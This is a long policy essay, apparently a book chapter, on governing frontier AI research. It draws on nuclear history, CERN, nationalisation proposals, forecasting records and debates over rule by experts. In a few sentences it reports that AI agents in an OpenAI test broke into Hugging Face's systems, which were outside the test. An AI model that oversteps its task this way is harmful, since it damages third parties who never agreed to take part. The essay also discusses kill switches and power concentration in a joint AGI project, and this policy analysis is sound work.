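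The committee met on 29 and 30 October 1949. According to its report to Lilienthal, who now chaired the Commission, the members first spoke to a senior diplomat, an intelligence official and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (General Advisory Committee, 1949). Glenn Seaborg, a chemist, was in Europe. The other eight members all opposed a crash programme, although they thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years.

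Six members, including Oppenheimer, wrote that the dangers to mankind "wholly outweigh any military advantage" (Oppenheimer (1949), in *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*). The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the hydrogen bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted the United States to invite other countries to join it in pledging not to develop one. The committee believed that, even without a hydrogen bomb of its own, the United States could retaliate against a Soviet hydrogen bomb attack with its large stock of atomic bombs.

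The advisers knew more than almost anyone about whether the weapon would work, and something about its military value, though many generals disagreed with them. They had no special authority on whether a country should own a weapon that could destroy any city. Because they stated their moral objection openly instead of disguising it as a technical doubt, an elected politician could accept their physics and still reject their conclusion.

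The members of the Atomic Energy Commission split 3–2 against the hydrogen bomb programme and acknowledged that they could not settle the question. Truman consulted the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Defense Secretary Louis Johnson. On 31 January 1950, after a meeting of about seven minutes, he ordered the work to continue. Truman answered to voters, but they had hardly taken part in the debate because most of it was secret.

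The United States tested its first hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb of comparable design three years later. *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (Scientific American, 1975) called the committee's advice "basically correct". Nobody can test this judgement, because it depends on what the Soviet Union would have done if the United States had held back. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, later wrote that Stalin's government would have treated American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness.

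### Oppenheimer's hearing and the end of the Commission

In December 1953 the Commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance. Its chairman was now Lewis Strauss, who had supported the hydrogen bomb as a commissioner in 1949. The charges cited Oppenheimer's past Communist associations and also his opposition to the bomb.

At the hearing in spring 1954 the Commission's lawyer, Roger Robb, asked Oppenheimer whether he had opposed only a crash programme or the weapon itself. Robb quoted a statement Oppenheimer had signed, which said a super bomb "should never be produced". According to TIME's *The Oppenheimer Case*, Oppenheimer conceded that the statement opposed the programme. The hearing panel found him loyal but recommended, by two votes to one, against restoring his clearance. The commissioners agreed by four votes to one in June, a day before the clearance would have expired anyway.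 They said they based this on his character and associations rather than his advice. In 2022 Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision because the process had been unfair.

Oppenheimer's case gave later government scientists a reason to keep unpopular advice to themselves. It also shows how a state that controls a field's secrets can exclude a critic from it. He could still speak in public, but he could no longer see the evidence that nuclear policy depended on. The researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 could look for work at another lab, but if one national laboratory did all frontier AI research, a scientist who lost her clearance could not do that research anywhere else.

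The Commission also lost public trust because it had to both encourage the nuclear industry and license its reactors. Congress gave it these two jobs in 1954, when it allowed companies to own reactors. By the early 1970s critics, including some of the Commission's own experts, believed it was playing down doubts about the systems meant to cool a reactor in an emergency. President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974, ending what the historian Alice Buck calls the Commission's 28-year stewardship of nuclear energy. The Act gave safety regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and research and development to a separate agency that became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

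Lilienthal's group deliberately combined development and control in one body, and Congress later separated them. Both had good reasons. People who design reactors know where to look for hidden dangers, but an agency that wants more reactors will be tempted to approve a bad one. If a state built its own frontier models, its researchers could advise the regulator and work there for a few years at a time, but a separate agency should decide whether the models were safe enough to use.

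### CERN and its AI versions

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is run jointly by its member states. Twelve states founded it in 1954, and it now has 25 members. Each sends two delegates to its Council, usually an official and a scientist. Members contribute roughly in proportion to national income, but each has one vote. The Council approves the research programme and the budget, and appoints the director-general.

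Much of CERN's agenda comes from scientists. Groups from universities around the world propose experiments, and committees of physicists review them. A separate Scientific Policy Committee advises on priorities, and the CERN Council chooses its members for their scientific standing, regardless of nationality. The member governments then decide what they will pay for. CERN's founding convention rules out work for military purposes and requires the laboratory to make its results generally available.

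People who propose a "CERN for AI" mainly want to copy CERN's pooled funding and shared equipment. Demis Hassabis has suggested an international laboratory for the last steps towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work. In 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published a blueprint for a European institution and estimated its cost at about €30–35 billion over the first three years.

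An AI laboratory would find CERN's openness much harder to copy. CERN's measurements of the Higgs boson can't be used to build a weapon, whereas anyone with enough chips could run a frontier model once its weights were published. Few governments would promise to keep such a useful technology from their armed forces. The laboratory could publish its safety research and keep its most capable models secret, but outsiders would then be less able to check its work than they are to check CERN's.

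CERN also moves slowly. The Council approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, and the machine first circulated a beam in 2008. CERN could take that long partly because no company was trying to build a rival collider. A joint AI laboratory would have private competitors that release a new model every few months.

### Non-profit and public laboratories

In the *Journal of Democracy* in 2023, Yoshua Bengio, who leads the International AI Safety Report, proposed a network of publicly funded non-profit laboratories in several democracies. He argued that companies have a financial reason to take risks with safety, and that a government that controlled the most powerful AI could abuse it. Governments would pay for the laboratories but not run them. The laboratories would study safe AI and defences against dangerous systems, and if one failed or came under bad leadership, the others could carry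 on.

In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, with about $30 million from donors. Its researchers are trying to build an AI that estimates how likely a statement is to be true without pursuing goals of its own. They could use it to predict whether another system's actions would cause harm. A company might neglect this research, since customers will pay more for an agent that does their work. But LawZero's budget is tiny by the standards of frontier AI. OpenAI set up its business because it needed far more money for computing than donors would give its non-profit. Bengio's network would need governments to supply that money, or a law giving its scientists access to the companies' models.

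European governments have mostly chosen to pay for equipment. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced a €20 billion fund for four or five "gigafactories", data centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each. She compared the plan to a CERN for AI. In July 2026 Kalash described the EU as still raising the capital. The Commission has also started RAISE, a much smaller pilot of about €107 million, to give scientists computing power, data and funding for research with AI. Neither plan creates an institute to train a European frontier model, and the companies and universities that use the chips will decide what to do with them.

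In September 2026 Italy's Five Star Movement called for "state-run" AI to protect public institutions from the power of large technology companies. Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech's worst nightmare* (2026) objects that the proposal confuses state ownership with technological sovereignty, because a private Italian or European company could also keep data under Italian control.

The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is the main American programme for AI in public laboratories. The Energy Department is connecting the supercomputers and scientific data of its 17 national laboratories so that researchers can train scientific models and have AI agents test hypotheses. The mission aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade. Officials choose the problems, in areas such as fusion energy, new materials and nuclear security.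 Twenty-four organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed in December 2025 to collaborate on the mission. The government therefore directs how its laboratories use frontier AI, but it depends on private companies for the models.

### China's state-backed laboratories

China has public AI laboratories. The science ministry and the city of Beijing backed the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2018, which built some of the country's first very large models. The Shanghai AI Laboratory publishes the weights of its Intern models and also does safety research. Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen runs large computing systems and trained an early language model with Huawei. Government priorities shape the agendas of all three.

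Yet China's best-known models come from companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. The hedge fund High-Flyer created DeepSeek and funded its early work. The state has several ways to influence such companies without owning them. In 2021 a state-linked investor took a 1% stake in a Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. In 2025 government-backed investors set up a national AI fund worth 60 billion yuan, about $8 billion. A 2017 law requires all organisations to support state intelligence work. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States.

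A Chinese AI company therefore has considerable freedom over its technical work, but the state can interfere at any time. This is closer to the US government's command over private firms than to the Atomic Energy Commission. The main difference is that Anthropic could sue the Pentagon and criticise it in public, while a Chinese company would take an enormous risk by doing the same to the army. State control makes research accountable to the public only if the public can hold the state to account.

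### The American nationalisation debate

In June 2026 Sanders proposed that the largest AI companies pay a one-time 50% tax in shares, which a public wealth fund would hold. The government would vote the shares, sit on the boards and be able to block decisions that harmed the public, according to Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *On public ownership in AI, Trump and Bernie Sanders find common ground* (2026) reports that Sam Altman asked to meet Sanders and told him he wanted the public to own some equity, but less than half. Asked about public stakes that week, Trump liked the idea of a "partnership with the American public".

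OpenAI then offered the government a 5% stake. *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (Techdirt, 2026) puts its value at about $42.6 billion, based on the company's March valuation of $852 billion, and regards such a stake as a payment to keep Trump from attacking the company. Anthropic had not discussed a stake with the White House by July, a source told Reuters (PYMNTS, *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm*, 2026). Trump remained noncommittal in the autumn, replying "I might" when asked whether the government could take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic (Stan, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026).

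A 5% stake would give the public some of the profits but almost no say in research. It could also make regulation worse. If the government blocked an OpenAI model and the company's value fell by a fifth, the public's $42.6 billion stake would lose about $8.5 billion. The government would face a conflict similar to the Atomic Energy Commission's, between promoting an industry and regulating it. Sanders's plan would give the public real influence over research, but the conflict of interest would be ten times as large.

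The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the government to take full ownership of the AI companies. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026), he describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few untrustworthy rich men. He argues that because the public cannot see inside the labs, it has to wonder whether they are building something that could kill everyone or exaggerating to attract investors. Some readers thought he was proposing a bailout, partly because France had paid large sums for the companies it nationalised in the 1980s. He replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) that the owners should get nothing.

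Ackerman would rely on the Defense Production Act. The law lets a president require companies to put government orders first, but its power to requisition property lapsed in 1953. The Supreme Court also ruled in 1952 that Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. Congress could pass a new law, but the Constitution would still require the government to pay just compensation for any private property it took. Ackerman is right that the public cannot see enough of what the labs do, but compulsory inspections could solve much of that problem without a takeover.

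Newspapers often put Alex Karp, the chief executive of the data company Palantir, on the same side as Ackerman. In June he predicted that full nationalisation would become the mainstream position on the American left within two years (Constantin (2026), in *Palantir's Karp says Sanders will regret only asking for 50%*). In September he told CNBC that he believed the AI labs thought they had to be nationalised because otherwise all his clients would sue them. Asianet Newsable's *PLTR CEO Alex Karp Calls For AI Accountability* presents this as his own opinion, but the fuller quotation in NDTV's *Nationalise Us, Please* begins with "The view that I believe they have is". He thought that companies facing unlimited liability might ask the government for protection. But he said he was unsure what the government would do, and that giving it half of a company would make the company's value collapse.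 Il Foglio interprets the interview as an attempt to call the labs' bluff.

Karp has a commercial interest in the argument, because Palantir's clients worry that the labs will learn from their data. He is right that potential damages could exceed what any company can pay. But Congress dealt with the same problem in nuclear power without taking over the industry. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, reactor owners had to buy private insurance, the government covered further losses, and the law capped total liability. Nationalisation might leave victims worse off, since people can sue the federal government only where Congress has allowed it.

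Opponents of nationalisation include free-market think tanks and parts of the Pentagon. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer rejects both "hard" nationalisation (outright ownership) and "soft" versions such as equity stakes and profit-sharing. He argues that officials would have to decide which companies and technical approaches deserved support, whereas competition lets many firms try different ideas and eliminates the ones that fail. He prefers broad taxes and general regulation. His argument is good for products, because customers can reject a bad chatbot, but less persuasive for internal research, where customers cannot see what a lab is risking and competition gives the lab a reason to risk more.

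When asked about government ownership in September, Emil Michael said "I hope not", according to BOL News. He preferred to enforce existing laws when a product caused harm and doubted that new rules would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. He also warned against giving a few AI executives too much power. But he is much less opposed to the government telling companies what to do. Six months before the interview, his department had tried to force one of those executives to change a contract.

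Altman said in March that it might be better if building AGI were a government project, though he thought this unlikely on the current path, according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*.

### One project or several

A government that nationalised the labs would have to decide whether to merge them. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research group Forethought, compares one project with several on racing, security and concentration of power.

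A single project would have no Western competitor to race against. The gain might be small, though, because teams inside it could still compete, and regulation could also slow a race between companies. Competition also has some safety benefits, since companies look for faults in one another's systems and publish safety research to seem responsible.

The effect on a race with China is less clear. If the United States pooled its computing power, it might gain a longer lead and have room to slow down at a dangerous moment. But China might respond by merging its own projects, and a large bureaucracy might lose much of the advantage. A government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China would also find it politically difficult to pause.

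A single project would have fewer systems to secure and could use the government's best protection. It would also be a more valuable target, so foreign spies would try harder and start earlier. If it grew very large, having more employees and buildings would give them more ways to get in. The government could instead require several companies to have strong security, or provide it for them.

Forethought worried most about concentration of power. With one project, fewer outsiders would have both the skill and the motive to expose wrongdoing. The project would have less reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker AI, and it would probably work more closely with the president. These conditions could make it easier for a small group to seize power. Lawmakers could write checks and balances into the project's rules, but its leaders might ignore them once it became powerful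 enough, whereas a company with competitors has to keep selling good products to survive.

Forethought tentatively concluded that centralisation would do more harm than good, but stressed how uncertain this was. It thought that either arrangement would be much better if designed well than if designed badly. For example, a single project might only train and test base models, then share models nearly as good as its best with private companies to adapt and sell. If there were several projects, a central body might have to approve any attempt to train a significantly more capable model.

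The 2024 analysis assumed that regulating a race between Western companies was feasible. By late 2026 Congress had still not passed a law to do this, so racing is now a stronger reason to favour a single project, although the danger from concentrated power has not decreased.

An international project might reduce that danger by giving several governments a share of control. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively favours one modelled on Intelsat, the organisation through which the United States and other countries jointly owned communications satellites. The project's nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training outside the project and hire one or more companies to do the project's work.

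The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as what values to train into a model or whether to release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least six of the nine founders.

Companies and other countries could buy up to 23% of the equity, but only countries could vote. If companies bought all 23% and the project counted only countries' votes, the American share of the vote would rise to 52 ÷ 77, or about 68%. The United States could then pass the two-thirds test alone, and only the second condition, the other founders' right to refuse, would stop it.

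The proposal also includes physical protections against an American takeover. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and every founder could shut the data centres down with a kill switch. If the technology allowed it, each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and at least six would have to cooperate to unlock them. Lilienthal's group proposed spreading atomic plants among countries for the same reason. The kill switches would create a new risk, because a founder could threaten to use one in an unrelated trade dispute.

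Belfield recommends a more gradual path to a joint project between the United States, its allies and companies. They would begin with a pilot, invest more if it worked, and only later bring in the remaining private projects and negotiate with rivals. This would give governments time to learn whether they could run a laboratory together before they gave up the alternatives, but the private race would continue for years.

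### What a public frontier laboratory would cost

Most public plans are small compared with the companies' spending. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time, or a little over $30 billion in today's money. CERN's yearly budget is roughly 1.3 billion Swiss francs. In December 2025, the Energy Department announced $320 million of early investments for the Genesis Mission.

In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years. That averages $125 billion a year, around 80 times CERN's budget. The EU's €20 billion gigafactory fund would cover a little over two months of that spending. Costs may keep rising. In a 2026 proposal, Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if computing power keeps growing at its recent pace.

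Buying the existing companies would be expensive too. OpenAI and Anthropic together would cost about $1.85 trillion, based on OpenAI's March valuation and the $1 trillion valuation that Anthropic was reportedly seeking before it sold shares. That is roughly what Congress approves each year for all discretionary programmes, including defence. A tax paid in shares, like Sanders's, would avoid the purchase price, but someone would still have to pay for new chips and electricity. The companies raise that money from customers and investors, whereas a state laboratory that refused to sell its models would have to get it from taxpayers.

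A public laboratory could do useful work for much less if it did not try to train the largest models. With $5 billion a year, 4% of Stargate's planned annual spending, it could hire several thousand researchers and buy a large amount of computing power. Its researchers could work on methods of controlling AI that no company has a reason to pay for. To test those methods on the most capable systems, they would still need the companies' permission or a law that gave them access.

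## The argument for expert stewardship

Whether a government licenses AI research or owns the laboratory, somebody has to decide which work is too dangerous to do. Expert stewardship is the view that qualified people should hold this power on the public's behalf. The argument for it has five steps:

1. Some frontier AI research puts people at risk who have not agreed to it.
2. Judging that risk takes knowledge that few people have.
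3. Experts at the companies have conflicts of interest, and elected officials lack the knowledge or the time.
4. An independent expert body would therefore make better decisions.
5. Making better decisions gives the body the right to decide.

The last step is a moral claim, so a person could accept everything before it and still reject the conclusion.

### Risk without consent

During an OpenAI test, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, where nobody had agreed to take part. AI could also expose people to much larger dangers without their agreement, including epidemics that could kill people who have never used a chatbot. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025), which runs large surveys of expert predictions, asked 46 biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters about human-caused epidemics. Their answers suggested that recent AI abilities could make such an epidemic two to five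 times as likely.

People constantly impose small risks on one another without consent, as drivers do on pedestrians, so lack of consent alone does little to show that imposing a risk is wrong. The philosopher Jason Brennan offers a more useful test in *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011), where he objects to undue risk, especially when a decision is momentous and the people affected cannot escape it. He imagines a physician who asks a witch doctor which drug to prescribe. Even if the drug happens to be the right one, the physician has done wrong by choosing it so carelessly. By this standard, a lab can wrong the public by running a dangerous experiment without proper precautions, even if nothing bad happens.

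Most frontier research, such as work to make a model's answers shorter, does not endanger bystanders. The risk from the rest is a reason to oversee it, but someone has to be able to identify which research is dangerous.

### How well experts forecast AI

Experts can judge risk by examining an existing system, for example by trying to break its safeguards. The government testers who found security flaws in ChatGPT Agent did this far better than most people could have. But experts also try to forecast what AI will be able to do in several years, and their record on this is much weaker.

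In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting world events, how well models would do by June 2025 on three standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The experts had given probabilities of only 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% to the results that models achieved, and the superforecasters underestimated progress even more. These forecasts all missed in the same direction, although a forecaster who gives an event a 25% chance is not proved wrong when it happens. Most experts in the biosecurity study made a similar mistake, expecting AI to cross one critical threshold no earlier than 2030 when it had already done so in early 2025.

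The institute now runs a regular survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. The experts answer carefully. They spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The superforecasters mostly qualified by predicting geopolitical events, so their skill may not carry over to AI.

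The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey, run from 20 April to 11 May 2026, that included a question about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute defined AGI strictly, as a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that they would, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

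The panel also predicted the longest software task that AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3 hours among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. AI had nearly met the experts' year-end forecast with more than seven months to go, and the experts had done only slightly better than the public.

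The AI Futures Project, a small research group that models AI progress mathematically, forecasts much earlier dates and revises them often. Its researchers moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026, according to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026), a LessWrong post. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that their forecasts had barely changed and that they felt somewhat more confident. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, then gave even odds that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. A company with such AI would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

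Less than three months later the group changed its mind. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all predicted that the superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was METR's report on Anthropic. From its estimate that the pace had doubled, with around 80% of the acceleration due to AI, they concluded that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. A simple calculation gives the same answer, if AI's share is 80% of the doubling on a logarithmic scale:

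2^0.8 ≈ 1.7

The same calculation gives about 1.2 at the low end of METR's range (1.3 times) and about 2.4 at the high end (3 times), so the forecast depends on a very uncertain number. A politician who heard the same warning from METR and the AI Futures Project should not count it as two independent opinions.

Even under the group's most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up of that size by November had been less than 4%. Changing a forecast after such a surprise is good practice, but Lifland and colleagues could not confidently explain why their model had been wrong, which makes the new version harder to trust.

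The AI Futures Project thinks AI may well surpass top experts before 2028, while the median expert on the institute's panel gave an easier milestone only a 25% chance of being reached by 2039. The panel answered months before METR published its estimate, so its members may since have moved closer to the project's view, but one report is unlikely to have closed a gap of more than a decade.

The field's most honoured scientists disagree just as sharply about danger. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, the technology behind today's models. In 2023 Hinton and Bengio signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. LeCun did not sign it. In October 2024 LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Wall Street Journal that such fears were "complete B.S." He argued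 that language models had no real understanding of the physical world and could not plan, and that engineers would build safeguards into any more capable design. That December Hinton told the BBC that he saw a 10–20% chance of AI wiping out humanity within three decades.

The break-ins of 2026 count against LeCun's low opinion of what language models can do, but they do not show whether engineers could build the safer kind of system he hopes for. Counting Hinton and Bengio as two votes against LeCun's one also helps little. LeCun worked under Hinton in the 1980s and alongside Bengio at Bell Labs, so the three are not independent in Goldman's sense.

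The case for expert stewardship is strong in testing frontier models, because few people know how to do it. It is weaker for the long-term course of AI, where experts' errors and disagreements suggest that nobody has the knowledge that would justify putting experts in charge.

### Disagreement as a reason for caution

Supporters of stewardship can reply that disagreement among experts is itself a reason to be careful. Suppose, to take invented figures, that one group of experts gives a training run a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and another group says 0.01%. A legislature that cannot tell which group is right might give each half the weight:

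0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 0.01% ≈ 2.5%

Even if the legislature thinks the pessimists have only a one in ten chance of being right, its overall estimate of the risk should be about 0.5%, or 50 times the optimists' figure. Doubt about the pessimists therefore lowers that estimate much less than it first seems to. If the catastrophe would be permanent and a delay would be temporary, it makes sense to wait for better evidence.

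This is a good argument, but it needs limits. Somebody predicts disaster in almost any field, so a regulator would have to ask for a plausible account of how the harm would happen and some evidence that the steps are possible. Waiting also has to produce information, so a six-month pause is worth more if testers use it to examine a model. Caution has drawbacks too, such as delaying medical discoveries. LeCun has argued that exaggerated fears would lead to rules that leave AI in the hands of a few companies.

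The reply is also a weaker argument for expert stewardship than its supporters might hope. A legislator does not need to understand neural networks to see that Hinton and LeCun disagree, or to decide that a 2.5% chance of catastrophe is too high. If uncertainty is the reason for caution, elected politicians can choose caution themselves and ask experts to help carry it out.

### Companies and politicians

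Company scientists have conflicts of interest, such as shares in their employers. This does not make them dishonest, but it is a good reason not to give them the final decision. Independent experts who hope to work at a lab can have a milder version of the same conflict.

The claim about politicians is weaker. *Representative Democracy as Defensible Epistocracy* (Landa and Pevnick, 2019) describes how much a good legislator has to know. She has to judge experts' advice on many subjects and make deals with colleagues who represent very different voters. No member of Congress could also read every safety evaluation, but politicians can hire advisers, and some already know the subject. Jay Obernolte, who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, has a master's degree in artificial intelligence.

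The political scientists Landa and Pevnick also think that elections can make officials more competent than ordinary citizens. Officials who want to keep their jobs have a reason to study the issues, and voters can replace those who do badly. Landa and Pevnick admit that many existing democracies largely fail to get these benefits. Elections work especially poorly as a check on AI policy if voters cannot see what the labs are doing.

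Politicians mostly lack time and detailed information. That is a reason to delegate case-by-case decisions, just as Congress delegates the approval of individual drugs. It is a much weaker reason to keep politicians out of deciding how much risk to allow in general.

### What independence did for central banks

An expert body might know more than politicians but still make worse decisions, for example because it is slow or too close to industry. The best evidence on whether insulating experts from politics improves results comes from central banks. Many countries have made theirs more independent since the late 1980s, and economists have spent decades measuring what happened to inflation.

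Early evidence suggested that central bank independence lowered inflation without harming the rest of the economy. In *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, Alesina and Summers (1993) compared 16 developed countries and concluded that politically controlled central banks were more likely to produce high and variable inflation. They found little sign that political control affected growth or unemployment.

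But a correlation across 16 countries could have other causes. Where voters hate inflation, for instance, they may demand both an independent bank and the policies that keep prices stable. *Central bank independence and inflation performance* found that the structure of the labour market and the exchange rate system also helped explain the differences between countries. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* separated the kinds of independence. Isolating a bank's board from politics had a negligible effect, while limits on using the bank to finance government deficits seemed to drive the results.

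Later findings were mixed. Klomp and de Haan (2010), in *Inflation and Central Bank Independence*, pooled 59 studies and found significant publication bias, but also a genuine effect of independence on inflation after allowing for that bias. Parkin (2014), in *The Effects of Central Bank Independence and Inflation Targeting On Macroeconomic Performance*, found that independence lowered inflation in 26 advanced economies between 1980 and 2011, but that giving the bank an explicit inflation target worked better.

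The strongest doubts come from a study of 60 countries between 1998 and 2010, summarised in VoxEU's *Central bank independence and inflation*. The study used statistical methods designed to separate cause from correlation. In its main analysis, a decade of legal independence changed inflation by an estimated 0.01 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.48 to 1.50. This range is too wide to show whether independence lowered inflation substantially, raised it or had no effect. Analyses that made different assumptions about causes produced estimated reductions of up to 0.61 points.

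*Long run inflation* (Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli, 2025) found much larger effects over a longer period, using an index that scores central bank laws in 155 countries from 1972 to 2023. It estimated that moving from the least independent quarter of the index to the most independent would eventually cut annual inflation by about 3.7 percentage points in an advanced economy and 10.3 points in a developing one. The benefits took years to appear. This may partly explain the difference from the VoxEU result, which covered only about a decade and missed the high inflation of the 1970s and 1980s.

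In *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline?*, Jung, Romelli and Farvaque used the same index to study how well central banks controlled the growth of the money supply. Larger reforms took ten years to have their full effect, and reforms worked best in democracies. The two studies do not independently confirm each other, because Romelli created the index and co-wrote both. One also has an author at Ireland's central bank and the other appeared in a European Central Bank series, so central bankers were partly studying the benefits of their own independence. However, the sceptical VoxEU column has ties to the Swiss National Bank, so central bank ties do not always lead to favourable conclusions.

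Central bank independence probably lowers inflation, though nobody knows by how much. But this does not show that any independent panel of experts will make better decisions. Parkin's result suggests that a clear goal matters at least as much as independence, and the Congressional Research Service's suggests that a firm rule about deficits matters more than protecting board members. Central bankers can also judge their performance from monthly inflation figures. An AI body that allowed a slightly too dangerous experiment would usually get no such warning, because most of these experiments end without an accident.

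An independent AI body is therefore most likely to improve on politicians' decisions where it can measure its results, as when it tests whether a safeguard withstands a determined attack. The central bank evidence offers hardly any support for letting such a body decide how fast the whole field should advance.

### What makes an expert the boss?

The philosopher David Estlund denies that an expert body would have the right to decide just because it would decide better. In *Democratic Authority* (2007), he grants that political questions have better and worse answers and that some people know more of the better ones. But he replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" and calls the move from knowledge to power the "expert/boss fallacy".

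People often compare government to medicine, where nobody would hold a vote on a diagnosis. Estlund points out that a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Even a surgeon who is certain that an operation would help may not force it on a patient who refuses. Most citizens have never consented to their government, so political power needs another justification, which Estlund thinks must be acceptable to all "qualified" points of view. He leaves open exactly which views qualify, but he excludes people whose objections rest on something vicious, such as a belief that their race should rule.

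Rule by experts fails this test because reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. Even if the pope knew God's will, that would not entitle Catholics to force their doctrine on atheists. Similarly, AI bodies led by Hinton and by LeCun would both have superb credentials but might make opposite decisions, and a reasonable citizen could object to either. *Authority and Expertise* argues that obeying an expert helps a citizen only if she can identify a reliable one more easily than she can judge the question herself. Different citizens will have reason to trust different experts, so no expert gains authority over all of them.

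Experts may also share biases that their knowledge does not correct. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. Experts may be more optimistic because they understand the technology better, or because they are the kind of people who benefit from it. A citizen could reasonably suspect the second explanation, which experts could not easily disprove.

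Brennan gives the best-known defence of epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. He argues that citizens have a right not to have important decisions forced on them by incompetent or morally unreasonable people. If a jury convicted a defendant without listening to the evidence, it would be unjust to enforce the verdict. Brennan thinks the same is true of an electorate that chooses a government in ignorance. He therefore favours limiting the vote to citizens who can show they are competent, perhaps by passing an exam.

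He replies to Estlund that he claims only that incompetent people should not be bosses, not that experts should be. He accepts that a voting exam would fail Estlund's test, because reasonable people would disagree about where to set the pass mark. But he thinks universal suffrage is even more unjust, and that a society may have to choose the lesser injustice.

*Against Epistocracy* argues that Brennan's later book, *Against Democracy*, does not show why his experts would avoid mistakes as damaging as those of ordinary voters. Social scientists often disagree, and people who know a lot about politics tend to be more dogmatic. The record of AI forecasts is another reason to doubt that experts would avoid such mistakes.

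Brennan's principle is still useful for AI, and applying it does not require taking away anyone's vote. His complaint about careless decisions fits a chief executive who approves a dangerous training run without reading the test results. It also fits an expert panel that approves the run after a hasty review, however distinguished its members. But the principle is only a reason to rule out careless decision-makers, so giving the job to any particular group of experts would need a separate argument.

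Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes calls for more people to take part in more decisions about AI, from its design to its use. He argues that such participation duplicates existing institutions and takes a great deal of time and money, which can itself cause injustice. For example, a nurse who works night shifts will find it harder to attend a hearing than a company lobbyist will. Himmelreich wants to make government agencies and officials more democratic in how they work, and he does not defend rule by experts.

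Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, respond that many arguments against democratizing AI seem plausible at first but rest on misconceptions, of which they list eight. The dispute is partly about what "democratizing" means, since a citizens' jury on one dangerous experiment requires far less of people than a vote on every design choice. Himmelreich has a good case against voting on every design choice. Neither side's argument implies that experts should have the last word.

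### A delegated task

Having a right to decide is different from being given the job of deciding. If experts' knowledge gave them a right to decide, the public would wrong them by overruling them, at least while they remained the most knowledgeable. An expert who holds a delegated task has only the powers that others have given her, and they can take those powers back. Airline pilots make life-and-death decisions that passengers could not make, but they did not write the rules of aviation and can lose their licences.

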